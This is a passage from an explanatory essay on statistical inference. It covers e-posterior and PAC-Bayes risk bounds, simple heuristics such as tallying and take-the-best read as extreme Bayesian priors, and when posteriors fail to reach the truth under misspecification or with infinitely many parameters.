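A Bayesian would average the loss over the posterior instead. That average is correct if the prior is, but it can be far too low otherwise. With the bound R̄, the actual loss L divided by R̄ is at most one on average, whatever the prior and the true θ. This is because R̄ is at least L/S_θ at the true θ, so L/R̄ is at most S_θ, whose average is at most one. If the analyst chooses the bets badly, "the bounds get loose rather than wrong", in Grünwald's words.

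These bounds can get very loose. For example, an analyst might have 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1, use the prior N(0, 0.5²), and estimate θ by the average of the data, which has a risk of 0.01. The analyst follows one of Grünwald's suggestions and keeps half of each stake out of the bet, which prevents the e-posterior from becoming very large near the average. The bound on the squared error is then 0.033 if the average is 0, but 0.61 if the average is 3, about 60 times the real risk. With an average of 3, the ordinary posterior gives an expected squared error of 0.0096 for its own estimate, while the risk of that estimate is about 0.023 if θ is 3. The Bayesian figure is too low by a factor of 2.4, but many people would find it more useful than a valid bound of 0.61.

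A different bet gives a much better bound. For each candidate θ, Grünwald puts half the stake on a value slightly above it and half on one slightly below. The bound is then 1.45/n, or 0.0145 with 100 observations, wherever the true value lies. This bet uses no prior knowledge of θ, yet its bound is tighter than the strong prior's bound at the centre of that prior. It works this well only if the analyst can predict the sample size. Otherwise, the bound grows by a factor of about log n. Grünwald has no general recommendation for choosing the bets and says the question needs more research.

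The e-posterior is most useful when the stakes depend on the data. Grünwald constructs an extreme case with a flat prior, in which the importance of the decision equals the sample size and the study stops only when its estimate is bad. The posterior expected loss is always 1, but the actual average loss can be arbitrarily large. No real study would follow this stopping rule, because it requires knowing the true value. But researchers sometimes stop when the results look striking, and a posterior from a convenient prior can then understate the risk.

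### The same price in machine learning

PAC-Bayes bounds limit how badly a prediction rule will do on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, begins with M prediction rules whose errors lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, all of them satisfy

error on new data ≤ error on n observed cases + √(log(M/ε) / 2n)

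The analyst can then pick the rule that did best on the observed cases, and the bound still applies. Alquier attributes the log M in the bound to the need to learn which rule is best.

This version gives each rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability ε. If rule k gets a share πₖ instead, 1/πₖ replaces M in its bound, and the guarantee still holds because the failure probabilities still add up to ε. With ten rules, 1,000 cases and ε = 0.05, equal shares add 5.1 percentage points to the observed error. If one rule gets a share of 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each, the bound adds 3.9 points for that rule and 6.2 for each of the others. The strong prior matters less here than in the gene example because 1/πₖ appears inside a logarithm and a square root.

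For infinitely many rules, PAC-Bayes bounds replace log M with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a prior over the rules, fixed in advance, and the distribution from which the analyst finally draws a rule. If the data lead to rules with low prior probability, the divergence is large and the bound is loose. Grünwald notes that PAC-Bayes methods usually build the loss function into the final distribution, which therefore suits only one kind of decision, whereas the same e-posterior works for any loss.

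### What still has to be right

These methods protect against a wrong prior but not against a wrong description of the data. Pratt's interval needs the correct noise level. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the analyst assumes 1, coverage at the prior's centre drops from 95% to about 81%, the same as for the standard interval. In the gene example, the same mistake would make the expected payoff of each gene's bet grow by 17% per patient when the treatment does nothing. Most of these bets would still lose money, but a few would pay enough to push the average payoff above one, and the 5% limit on false positives would no longer hold. If a researcher staked everything on one gene and checked after every patient, the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be roughly one in five.

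Grünwald assumes in all his examples that the model is correct, but e-values don't always require a full model. Other researchers have constructed e-values for the mean of any bounded quantity without assuming the shape of its distribution. Researchers have systematically developed methods for building e-values only since 2019, and many common problems that have p-values still lack e-values.

PAC-Bayes bounds require no model of how the errors arise, but in their basic form they require new cases to come from the same population as the observed ones. FAB-PPI depends on a similar assumption, that the cases with reliable measurements are representative of those without. If researchers inspect only the forest plots near roads, where the model happens to be accurate, they will underestimate its errors elsewhere. The prior will then shorten an interval that may well miss the true value.

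## Simple heuristics as extremely strong priors

People often make predictions with simple rules, which psychologists call heuristics when they ignore part of the available information. If the data can never change some feature of a rule, using that rule amounts to having an extremely strong prior about the feature, even if no prior seems to be involved. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, write that heuristics "bet" that the environment will fit them rather than trying to fit the environment.

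One of their examples is guessing which of two American cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants. The guesser has six cues and codes each as 1 if it points to more homelessness and 0 if it doesn't. The table lists the cues from most to least reliable.

| Cue | Chicago | New Orleans | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm climate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
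| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless per million | 6,618 | 2,671 | 5,024 |

Tallying counts the ones. Chicago has four and New Orleans three, so tallying picks Chicago. Take-the-best goes down the list and stops at the first cue on which the cities differ. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, but Chicago has fewer vacant homes, so take-the-best also picks Chicago, without using the other four cues. Both rules are right about this pair. They are wrong about Chicago and New York, because both pick New York, which has rent control and more ones. They would disagree about Chicago and an imaginary city with rent control and no other ones, since tallying would pick Chicago and take-the-best would pick the imaginary city.

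Tallying requires only the direction of each cue. Take-the-best also requires a ranking, which usually comes from each cue's validity:

v = R / (R + W)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions the cue makes on its own, counting only pairs whose two members differ on that cue. Rent control has a validity of 0.90. Multiple regression, the standard statistical alternative, uses past cases to estimate a weight for every cue, allowing for correlations between cues, and then adds up the weighted cues.

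### When simple rules predict better than regression

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that regression often predicts no better than either heuristic, even though it uses more information. He put all the variables on the same scale, gave them equal weights with signs chosen in advance, and added them up. The table compares how well these sums, the predictions of expert or student judges, and regression tested on cases it had not used correlated with the actual outcomes.

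| Outcome | Cases | Variables | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression in the two small studies and worse in the large one. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per variable to outperform equal weights. The psychiatric study had 78 observations per variable and the Illinois study had nine. The Oregon study had 37, but Dawes estimated the regression weights from half the students, which left about 18. The judges in the Oregon study were the admissions committee, and their figure is based on only 23 students.

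Dawes also tried weights drawn at random, keeping only the right signs. In the Oregon study, the resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.39 with the outcome, as good as regression. One reason is that different weightings of the same variables tend to give similar answers. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

People choose the variables and their signs, and they are much better at this than at combining the information. In a study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

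His best-known example subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they make love. The difference was negative for all 12 unhappy couples in one study but for only two of the 30 happy ones. In later studies, it had a correlation of 0.40 with happiness when couples rated their happiness before counting and 0.81 when they rated it afterward. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) advises asking about happiness first, because counting can cause a crisis.

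A single variable can predict more accurately than experts. When 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, each classified 44 correctly on average. A rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 48 correctly.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced take-the-best in 1996 with a contest on one question, which of two German cities is larger. According to the forum post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, tying for first place with a weighted version of tallying. Commenters there asked whether a single contest chosen by the rule's inventors was representative. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) had already run a broader test on 20 datasets, with subjects from house prices to rainfall. For each dataset, they estimated each method's parameters on half the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated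 this 1,000 times. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reports the methods' average accuracy on new cases.

| Method | Cues split into high and low | Original values |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | not reported |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |

Psychologists call results like those in the first column less-is-more effects. But splitting every cue at its median, so that a city is either warm or cold, lowers regression's accuracy by eight percentage points. With the original values, take-the-best only ties with regression. The tie is still remarkable because take-the-best then relies on a single cue nearly every time, since two cities almost never have exactly the same temperature.

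Take-the-best has a clear advantage when there is very little data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test on 19 of the datasets, using two to ten training cases. Take-the-best was right 74% of the time with seven cases and the original values, close to its best possible result. Regression on the original values needed six cases to overtake a rule that uses the cues in random order.

### Why ignoring information can help

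Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain these results in terms of bias and variance. A heuristic is biased because it cannot represent how much each cue matters, but its variance is low because it has few parameters to estimate. When data are scarce, the lower variance can outweigh the bias.

A simple case shows how scarce the data have to be. Suppose the cues are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the true weights have standard deviation s around their average. With n observations, regression estimates each weight with an average squared error of σ²/n. Equal weights, set at the true average, have an average squared error of s². Equal weights are therefore more accurate if

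s² < σ²/n, or n < σ²/s²

This is the break-even condition for a prior with no spread. (Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which of two options scores higher, so tallying works without knowing the average weight.) The next table uses σ = 1 and s = 0.1, and its last column adds a normal prior whose spread matches that of the weights.

| Observations | Error per weight, regression | Equal weights | Correct normal prior |
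|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

Equal weights give a lower error than regression below 100 observations and a higher error above 100. The correct prior beats both at every sample size. Its advantage is largest at 100 observations, where it halves the error. At 25 and 400 observations, it lowers the error by a fifth compared with the better of the other two methods.

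The best heuristic also depends on the environment, an idea that Gigerenzer and his colleagues call ecological rationality. Tallying suits environments where the cues are about equally useful, while take-the-best suits those where a few cues dominate. If each cue's weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it, as with ½, ¼ and ⅛, no combination of lesser cues can outweigh a better one. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as the weighted sum, so no linear rule can beat it. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such weights in four of the 20 datasets. Adding cues tends to help tallying, because later cues can correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

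### Tallying as an infinitely strong prior

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), turned this informal comparison into a proof. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights. The minimizing weights are the posterior mean under a normal prior for each weight, centred on zero with standard deviation η, where θ = σ²/η². Setting θ to zero gives ordinary regression, and a larger θ corresponds to a narrower prior.

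As this prior narrows, all the weights shrink towards zero. For cues coded as in the cities example, each cue's weight becomes proportional to R − W, the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones. Because a cue with a better record still counts for more, narrowing the prior does not by itself produce tallying.

To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the direction of every cue is known. They cut off the half of each normal prior that has the wrong sign and call the result the half-ridge model. Suppose two uncorrelated cues have positive effects, and ordinary regression estimates their weights at 0.6 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The table shows the posterior means as the prior gets narrower.

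| Prior's scale η | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.26 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.0082 | 1.05 |

The ratio approaches 1 because the two parts of each weight shrink at different rates as η approaches 0. One part is the mean of the half-normal prior, which is about 0.8η for every cue. The other is the data's contribution, which differs between cues but shrinks with η², so it becomes negligible relative to the prior mean. In the limit, the prior's effective sample size is infinite, all the weights are equal whatever the data, and the rule is tallying.

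The exact shape of the prior hardly matters here. Parpart and colleagues show that the double-exponential prior behind the lasso also leads to tallying if the cue directions are known.

### Take-the-best needs a second step

Tallying and take-the-best ignore correlations between cues. If two cues nearly duplicate each other, regression accounts for the overlap, but a cue's validity is the same whether or not another cue repeats it. Parpart and colleagues therefore built a second model, whose prior suppresses only information about correlations.

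The model runs one regression for each cue. In the regression for rent control, the weight on rent control has a flat prior, and the weights on the other five cues have normal priors centred on zero with standard deviation η. If η is very large, all six regressions give the same weights as ordinary regression. As η approaches zero, the other cues' weights shrink to zero, and rent control's weight depends only on its own validity, v. The weight approaches 2v − 1, which is 0.80 for a validity of 0.90.

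The model then combines the results of the six regressions into one decision. If it uses only the regression with the largest result for the two cities, it picks the city favoured by the most valid cue that differs between them, which is take-the-best. If it counts how many regressions favour each city, it becomes a version of tallying that learns the cue directions from data.

The link to Bayes' theorem is weaker for take-the-best than for tallying. The prior explains why the rule ignores correlations, but following only the largest result is a separate assumption. Someone who believed that the cues carried independent evidence would normally add it up. Naive Bayes does this by weighting each cue by log(v/(1 − v)), where v is the cue's validity. Two cues with a validity of 0.80 then outweigh one with a validity of 0.90, whereas take-the-best would follow the single cue. In the 20-dataset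 contest, naive Bayes was right 73% of the time with split cues, two percentage points more than take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that their second model is misspecified, because it treats copies of one outcome as separate outcomes.

### Priors of intermediate strength

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 datasets from Czerlinski and colleagues, with the cues split at their medians. They formed all possible pairs of cases, trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs (two datasets were too small for 115) and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random training-test splits for each of about 20 prior strengths, ranging from a practically flat prior to a practically infinite strength.

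With the half-ridge model, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in every dataset at every training size. Regression limited to weights with the right signs also did better than tallying, even with ten training pairs. So when regression is given the same cue directions as tallying, the less-is-more effect disappears. Much of tallying's advantage over ordinary regression seems to come from having the right signs.

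The second model has to learn the cue directions from the training pairs, and the less-is-more effects return. With 10 or 20 pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beat it in 18. Intermediate priors still did better than tallying in all 20. According to the main text, intermediate priors also did best in every dataset for take-the-best, but according to the appendix, the peak was only "usually" in the middle.

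The house-price dataset has 22 houses, which form 231 pairs, and ten cues such as living space and number of bedrooms. After 20 training pairs, take-the-best was better than regression at predicting which house in a pair sold for more, but after 100 it was worse. The number of pairs overstates the amount of information, because each house appears in 21 of them and can turn up in both training and testing. When Parpart and colleagues kept the training houses out of the test, accuracy fell by a few percentage points, with the largest drop for models with weak priors. Less-is-more effects still occurred in the same datasets, and intermediate priors still did best.

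Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is "rarely, if ever optimal" and that it is better to use all of it and let the prior reduce its influence. The calculation with 25, 100 and 400 observations leads to the same conclusion, since the correct prior was always the most accurate. But in both comparisons the analyst has knowledge that may be hard to get.

### What happens when the cue directions are wrong

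In the half-ridge tests, the cue directions came from the complete datasets, including the pairs used for testing. Every prior strength was tested with these directions, so the comparison between strengths is fair. But the tests don't measure how well the model performs when someone has to guess the directions. A half-normal prior of any strength rules out weights with the sign opposite to the assumed direction, so no amount of data can correct a wrong guess.

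Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 students in Berlin for the directions of 51 cues in ten of the datasets. The students were right 67% of the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues then ran the heuristics with the direction most students chose for each cue, and compared them with versions that learned from half the cases.

| Source of the directions | Rule | Seven intuitive datasets | Three counterintuitive datasets |
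|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cases | Take-the-best | 68% | 68% |
| Half the cases | Tallying | 66% | 69% |
| Majority of students | Take-the-best | 68% | 42% |
| Majority of students | Tallying | 68% | 41% |

In the seven intuitive datasets, ordinary beliefs about the world worked as well as learning from half the cases. In the other three, which concerned mammals' sleep, highway accidents and fuel consumption, they did worse than tossing a coin. For instance, lower speed limits went with more accidents, not fewer as one might expect. Katsikopoulos and colleagues singled out these three datasets after seeing the students' poor results, so the split exaggerates how neatly problems divide into two kinds. Over all ten datasets, the students' directions gave 60% accuracy with either rule, compared with 68% and 67% when the rules learned from data.

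Even a small sample protects against such mistakes. In the simulations, the rules got a cue's direction right about 60% of the time with two training cases and 80% with ten. Getting the directions right mattered much more than getting the ranking right. With two training cases, the number of correct directions correlated with take-the-best's accuracy at between 0.6 and 0.7, while the correlation for the ranking did not exceed 0.2 at any sample size. A prior that favours the expected direction but gives the other some probability would let such small samples correct a bad guess.

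### Who chooses the strength?

An analyst must also choose the prior's strength. Parpart and colleagues' results show which strength was best for each dataset in hindsight, judged by accuracy on the test pairs. They found the best strength was roughly the same for small and large training sets, so an analyst with many similar past problems could estimate it from those, as in empirical Bayes. An analyst with only ten pairs and no earlier problems has very little data for estimating it.

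Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a biased mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than an unbiased one that relies on general-purpose methods. Supporters of heuristics can therefore reply that under deep uncertainty, where nobody knows how similar problems usually turn out, an analyst would have to guess the ideal prior. Predictions based on that guess might be worse than the heuristic's.

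The earlier numerical example supports this reply when data are scarce. With 25 observations, equal weights had an error of 0.0100 per weight and the correct prior had 0.0080. An analyst who thinks the weights vary twice as much as they do gets an error of 0.0125, so equal weights are better. With 100 observations, the same misjudgement gives an error of 0.0068, well below the 0.0100 from equal weights. The heuristic is a sensible choice when there are few observations and the analyst knows little about how the weights vary, but with more data even a rough prior does better.

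But deep uncertainty is also a problem for heuristics, which need the right cues and the right directions. A person who knows nothing about a new environment has no reason to trust the directions, and also has to choose between tallying and take-the-best. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which people acted as bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. After 24 pairs without feedback, they began to learn whether their answers were correct. Choices that matched take-the-best became more common when the correct answers mostly followed that rule, and less common when the answers depended on a weighted sum of all the cues. So people seem to adjust their strategy to the environment, but they need data to do it.

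An environment can also change after a rule is established. *Rules of thumb from Holocene to Anthropocene* describes how cultures have passed on simple rules for farming, foraging and legal judgement. These rules work because features of the environment recur, so the paper cautions about relying on them now that environments are changing rapidly.

### Learning a heuristic

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues propose an explanation for where heuristics come from. They trained a neural network on many simulated choices between two options, each described by four cues. The cues' true weights changed between tasks, and the network had ten trials per task to learn them. Training rewarded good predictions but penalised complexity, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's settings from a prior that favoured simple networks. PAC-Bayes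 bounds contain a similar penalty.

The network's strategy depended on the information available in advance. If the cues always came in order of importance, it learned to rely on the first one. If all the cues pointed in the same direction, it learned to weight them equally. With neither kind of information, it learned to use different weights for different cues. A network trained without the complexity penalty only tended towards the heuristics, mainly in the first few trials of each task, and moved away from them as it received more data.

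This complicates the idea that a heuristic is simply a strong prior. Knowing the cues' ranking or directions is prior knowledge, but the network used a heuristic consistently only when it was also penalized for complexity. A person may therefore use tallying because more complicated rules are not worth the effort, without believing that the cues matter equally.

Binz and colleagues tested their predictions in three experiments. In the first, 28 students in Marburg judged which of two aliens would win a sports competition on an unknown planet. The experimenters told them the cues were in order of importance, and the students chose correctly 68% of the time, about as often as a rule that uses only the best cue. Across the three experiments, the great majority of participants used the strategy the theory predicted. However, the experimenters supplied the rankings and directions of the cues,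 so the results show what people do with this knowledge, not how they acquire it.

Earlier research had given mixed results on how much people rely on heuristics. They rely on them more when they have to pay for information or retrieve it from memory. In one study that Binz and colleagues review, 72% of participants under a heavy memory load appeared to use take-the-best, compared with 56% of the others. When information is free and easy to see, most studies find that people combine several cues.

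*The ABC of Heuristics* (Valentin and colleagues, 2026) instead separates what people believe from what they notice. It interprets heuristics as approximate Bayesian computation, a method for problems where the likelihood is too difficult to calculate. The method draws parameter values from the prior, simulates the data each would produce, and keeps the values whose simulated data match the real data on a short summary, such as a count. The kept values approximate the posterior.

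In this account, a heuristic ignores information because the summary leaves it out, even if the prior is weak. Valentin and colleagues apply the idea to a standard choice between options with several cues. They also apply it to an experiment in which people watched when the parts of a system became active and worked out which part affected which. Their model was nearly as accurate as full Bayesian inference and described people's judgements better. It also reproduced the apparent switch from one heuristic to another when the environment changes.

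### Where the parallel stops

Tallying makes exactly the same choices as a Bayesian model with a suitable strong prior. This explains why tallying does well with little data, why it stops improving as data accumulate, and why getting a cue's direction wrong hurts it so much. But different priors can produce the same choices, and so can a limit on complexity or a crude summary of the data, so watching someone tally does not reveal what that person believes. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use heuristics or a more sophisticated strategy, with a prior of intermediate strength, that only looks like a heuristic.

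The equivalence also holds only for choices, not for confidence in them. In the half-ridge model, the prior that produces tallying is concentrated at zero, so taken literally it implies that none of the cues has any noticeable effect. The model still picks the city with more ones, but it gives that choice a probability barely above 50%, even if tallying is right 69% of the time. A prior concentrated on the same positive weight for every cue would give identical choices with more realistic confidence. The difference matters only to someone who needs the probability as well as the choice, such as someone deciding how much money to bet.

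## Whether any prior is safe, and how much risk a rational one may take

If tallying uses the wrong direction for a cue, no amount of data can correct the error. Most priors are less rigid, and in simple problems enough data will outweigh almost any mistake in them. But data cannot correct a prior that rules out the truth, and they may also fail to correct a prior when the problem has infinitely many parameters or the model of the data is wrong.

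### When posteriors find the truth

A prior is consistent at a value θ if, when θ is the true value, the posterior concentrates around θ with probability one as data accumulate. In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, any prior is consistent everywhere except possibly on a set of values to which the prior itself gives zero probability.

That exception can cover almost every parameter value. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) considers an agent whose prior puts all its probability on θ = 0. Doob's theorem holds for this agent, who will nevertheless be wrong forever unless θ is 0. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes this as the theorem's major drawback, since the theorem doesn't show which values belong to the exceptional set or how large that set is.

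*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) reports a more useful result, which the statistician David Freedman proved in 1963. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, like the toss of a coin or a die, a prior is consistent at a value exactly when it gives some probability to every region around that value, however small. The value itself may have probability zero. For example, a beta prior for a coin gives no probability to a chance of heads of exactly 0.6, but it is consistent at 0.6 because it gives some probability to every interval around it.

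If a prior gives a region zero probability, the posterior does too, however much data arrives. Suppose an analyst is sure that a coin doesn't favour heads, but it lands heads 60% of the time. With more flips, the posterior concentrates just below 50%, and the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

Enough evidence can overcome any prior probability except zero. Suppose the analyst believes a coin is fair but allows a one-in-a-million chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. If the coin is in fact biased this way, a typical run of tosses multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about 1.02 per toss, and the two hypotheses become equally probable after roughly 690 tosses. With a prior of one in a billion billion, this takes about 2,060 tosses. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving every conceivable possibility at least a little probability. He called this Cromwell's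 rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

### Problems with infinitely many parameters

When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can give some probability to every region around the truth and still converge on the wrong distribution. Freedman constructed such a prior over distributions of whole numbers. This can happen because two distributions count as close if they nearly agree about common outcomes, even if one gives far too little probability to rare ones. Rare outcomes eventually occur, and they can rule out distributions near the truth before others that are further away. Belot adds that typical priors fail for typical true distributions in problems of this kind, in a precise topological sense of "typical".

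In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz restored the guarantee by using a stricter measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. She proved that the posterior converges on the truth if the prior gives some probability to every region around it by that measure. But priors over whole distributions don't always meet this condition. In the best-known failure, an example Diaconis and Freedman published in 1986, the posterior can swing between two wrong values forever.

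Many people assume that such failures need a contrived prior. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake that he came across as a reviewer. An analyst has a guess H at the distribution of the data and is unsure how much weight the guess deserves. A standard prior called the Dirichlet process treats H as worth α observations, so after N real observations the estimate is

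(α × H + N × observed distribution) / (α + N)

With α fixed, the guess H has less influence as N grows. The analyst instead puts a prior on α, hoping to learn the right amount of shrinkage. However, distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are always discrete, so the model predicts repeated values, with fewer repeats when α is large. Continuous measurements never repeat, so under the model they are evidence for a larger and larger α, which puts more weight on H even if H fits badly.

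| Prior on α | What the estimate converges on |
|---|---|
| Half-normal | the truth |
| Exponential with mean 1 | about 68% truth and 32% guess |
| Half-Cauchy | the guess alone |

With the exponential prior, the analyst expects the guess to be worth about one observation, yet the guess still has nearly a third of the weight after a million observations. The half-Cauchy prior is the worst of the three because its heavy tail lets α grow faster than the number of observations. Heavy tails help when they let the estimate move towards the data, but in this model they keep it close to the guess. Linero suggests choosing α by how well the resulting estimate predicts observations left out of the fit.

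Consistency is also a weak requirement. According to *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2026), in some important problems the posterior converges to the truth, but at a different rate from the natural non-Bayesian method.

### When the model is wrong

A prior can only spread probability over the possibilities in the model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the coin is actually fair, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails after 100 tosses is ordinary, but it produces odds of about a million to one in favour of one of two equally wrong hypotheses.

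Their main experiments use ordinary regression. In the simplest version, they toss a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and let y be noise around zero. If it lands tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The best prediction is y = 0 everywhere, and the points at zero lie exactly on that line. The analyst considers polynomials up to degree 50, with a prior that gives substantial probability to the simplest one. The model's only error is its assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere.

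After 100 data points, the posterior favoured complicated curves that predicted badly. The easy points caused this. When Grünwald and van Ommen fitted the same model without them, it did very well. In the main experiments, which used other inputs, the posterior eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the model was correct, the extra variables did no harm.

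This happens because Bayes' theorem favours whatever mixture of curves gives the data the highest probability. No single curve in the model can describe noise that vanishes at one point, but a mixture of wiggly curves can come close, because the curves agree at that point and differ elsewhere. The mixture gives the data a higher probability than the best single curve does, but its average predicts y less accurately than that curve.

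Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' theorem. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well the resulting posteriors predict each data point from the earlier ones. It chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example. In their experiments, most versions of SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and about as well when it was right.

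A lower η amounts to a stronger prior. In ridge regression, η = 0.4 gives the same coefficients as cutting the prior's variance to 40% of its original value. So a stronger prior around zero would have protected the analyst from the wrong noise model. Estimating the prior's strength by empirical Bayes did not help, because that method also scores a prior by the probability it gives the data.

Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, repeated the experiments with other priors. With one that follows published guidelines for regression, standard Bayes did about as well as SafeBayes when half the points were easy, but its errors became about 20 times as large when three quarters were. Well-known non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model also did poorly on these data, so the weakness isn't limited to Bayesian statistics. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that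 they chose the set-up to cause trouble and that nobody knows how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no method of learning deserves more trust than another before the data arrive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

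So if all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

The theorems depend on treating all histories as equally likely, which is itself a very strong prior. Over 1,000 breakfasts, it gives a probability of more than 99.8% that between 45% and 55% of them will be tasty. It also makes the past irrelevant, since the chance of a tasty breakfast tomorrow is one half whatever happened before. Critics of Wolpert have pointed out that all methods must do equally badly in a world where there is nothing to learn.

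Wolpert replied that other distributions over histories could favour any method, and that anyone who prefers one method has to show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because Wolpert gives no good reason for the uniform distribution. They accept a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, which is that any fixed rule for turning data into predictions fails in some situations where another rule succeeds.

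So no prior can be safe in every situation. But many methods, including Bayesian ones, take a model as input along with the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it is enough to show that such a method performs well relative to the chosen model. The analyst then has to defend the model for the problem at hand, which is much easier than defending a claim about the whole universe.

### Must Bayesians be certain of success?

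Doob's theorem implies that all Bayesians must be certain they will converge on the truth, because a prior gives zero probability to the set of values at which it fails. Belot considers this a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality because it requires a kind of arrogance.

Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the sequence eventually becomes all zeros. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot considers an agent who is open-minded, meaning that whatever the digits so far, some continuation would bring the agent's probability for "yes" to at least 50%, and another would bring it below 50%.

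Two players could build a sequence by taking turns adding digits, as many as they like each time. On every turn, the second player can add digits that push the agent's probability up to 50% or more, then digits that push it back down, so the agent's opinion never settles, whatever the first player does. When the second player can always keep the sequence out of a set in this way, mathematicians call the set meagre and regard it as negligibly small. The sequences on which the agent succeeds form a meagre set, so in this sense failure is typical, even though the agent is certain it will succeed.

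Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that the argument works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Someone who requires this only for finite lists may doubt that their opinions will converge. Critics have objected that such "modest" probabilities can make an agent certain of a false hypothesis.

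Meagre sets may also be a poor guide to what an agent should expect. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando mentions the sequences in which the share of ones settles at one half. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one, but these sequences form a meagre set. By Belot's standard, the long-run behaviour of a fair coin would be atypical, and few people would revise their expectations about coins for that reason. Zaffora Blando also proves that success is both probabilistically and topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, although every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it is typical in only one of these senses.

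Belot's examples need infinitely many observations, but Bayesians have the same self-confidence with finite data. They expect their 95% intervals to contain the truth 95% of the time, however badly their priors fit the world. They need an outside check, such as a record of past predictions, to find out that they are wrong.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

If no prior is safe, a rational person has to decide how much risk to accept. In his 1896 essay "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James argued that two aims of people who want knowledge, believing truths and avoiding errors, can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James was answering the mathematician William Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle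 forever rather than risk a single wound.

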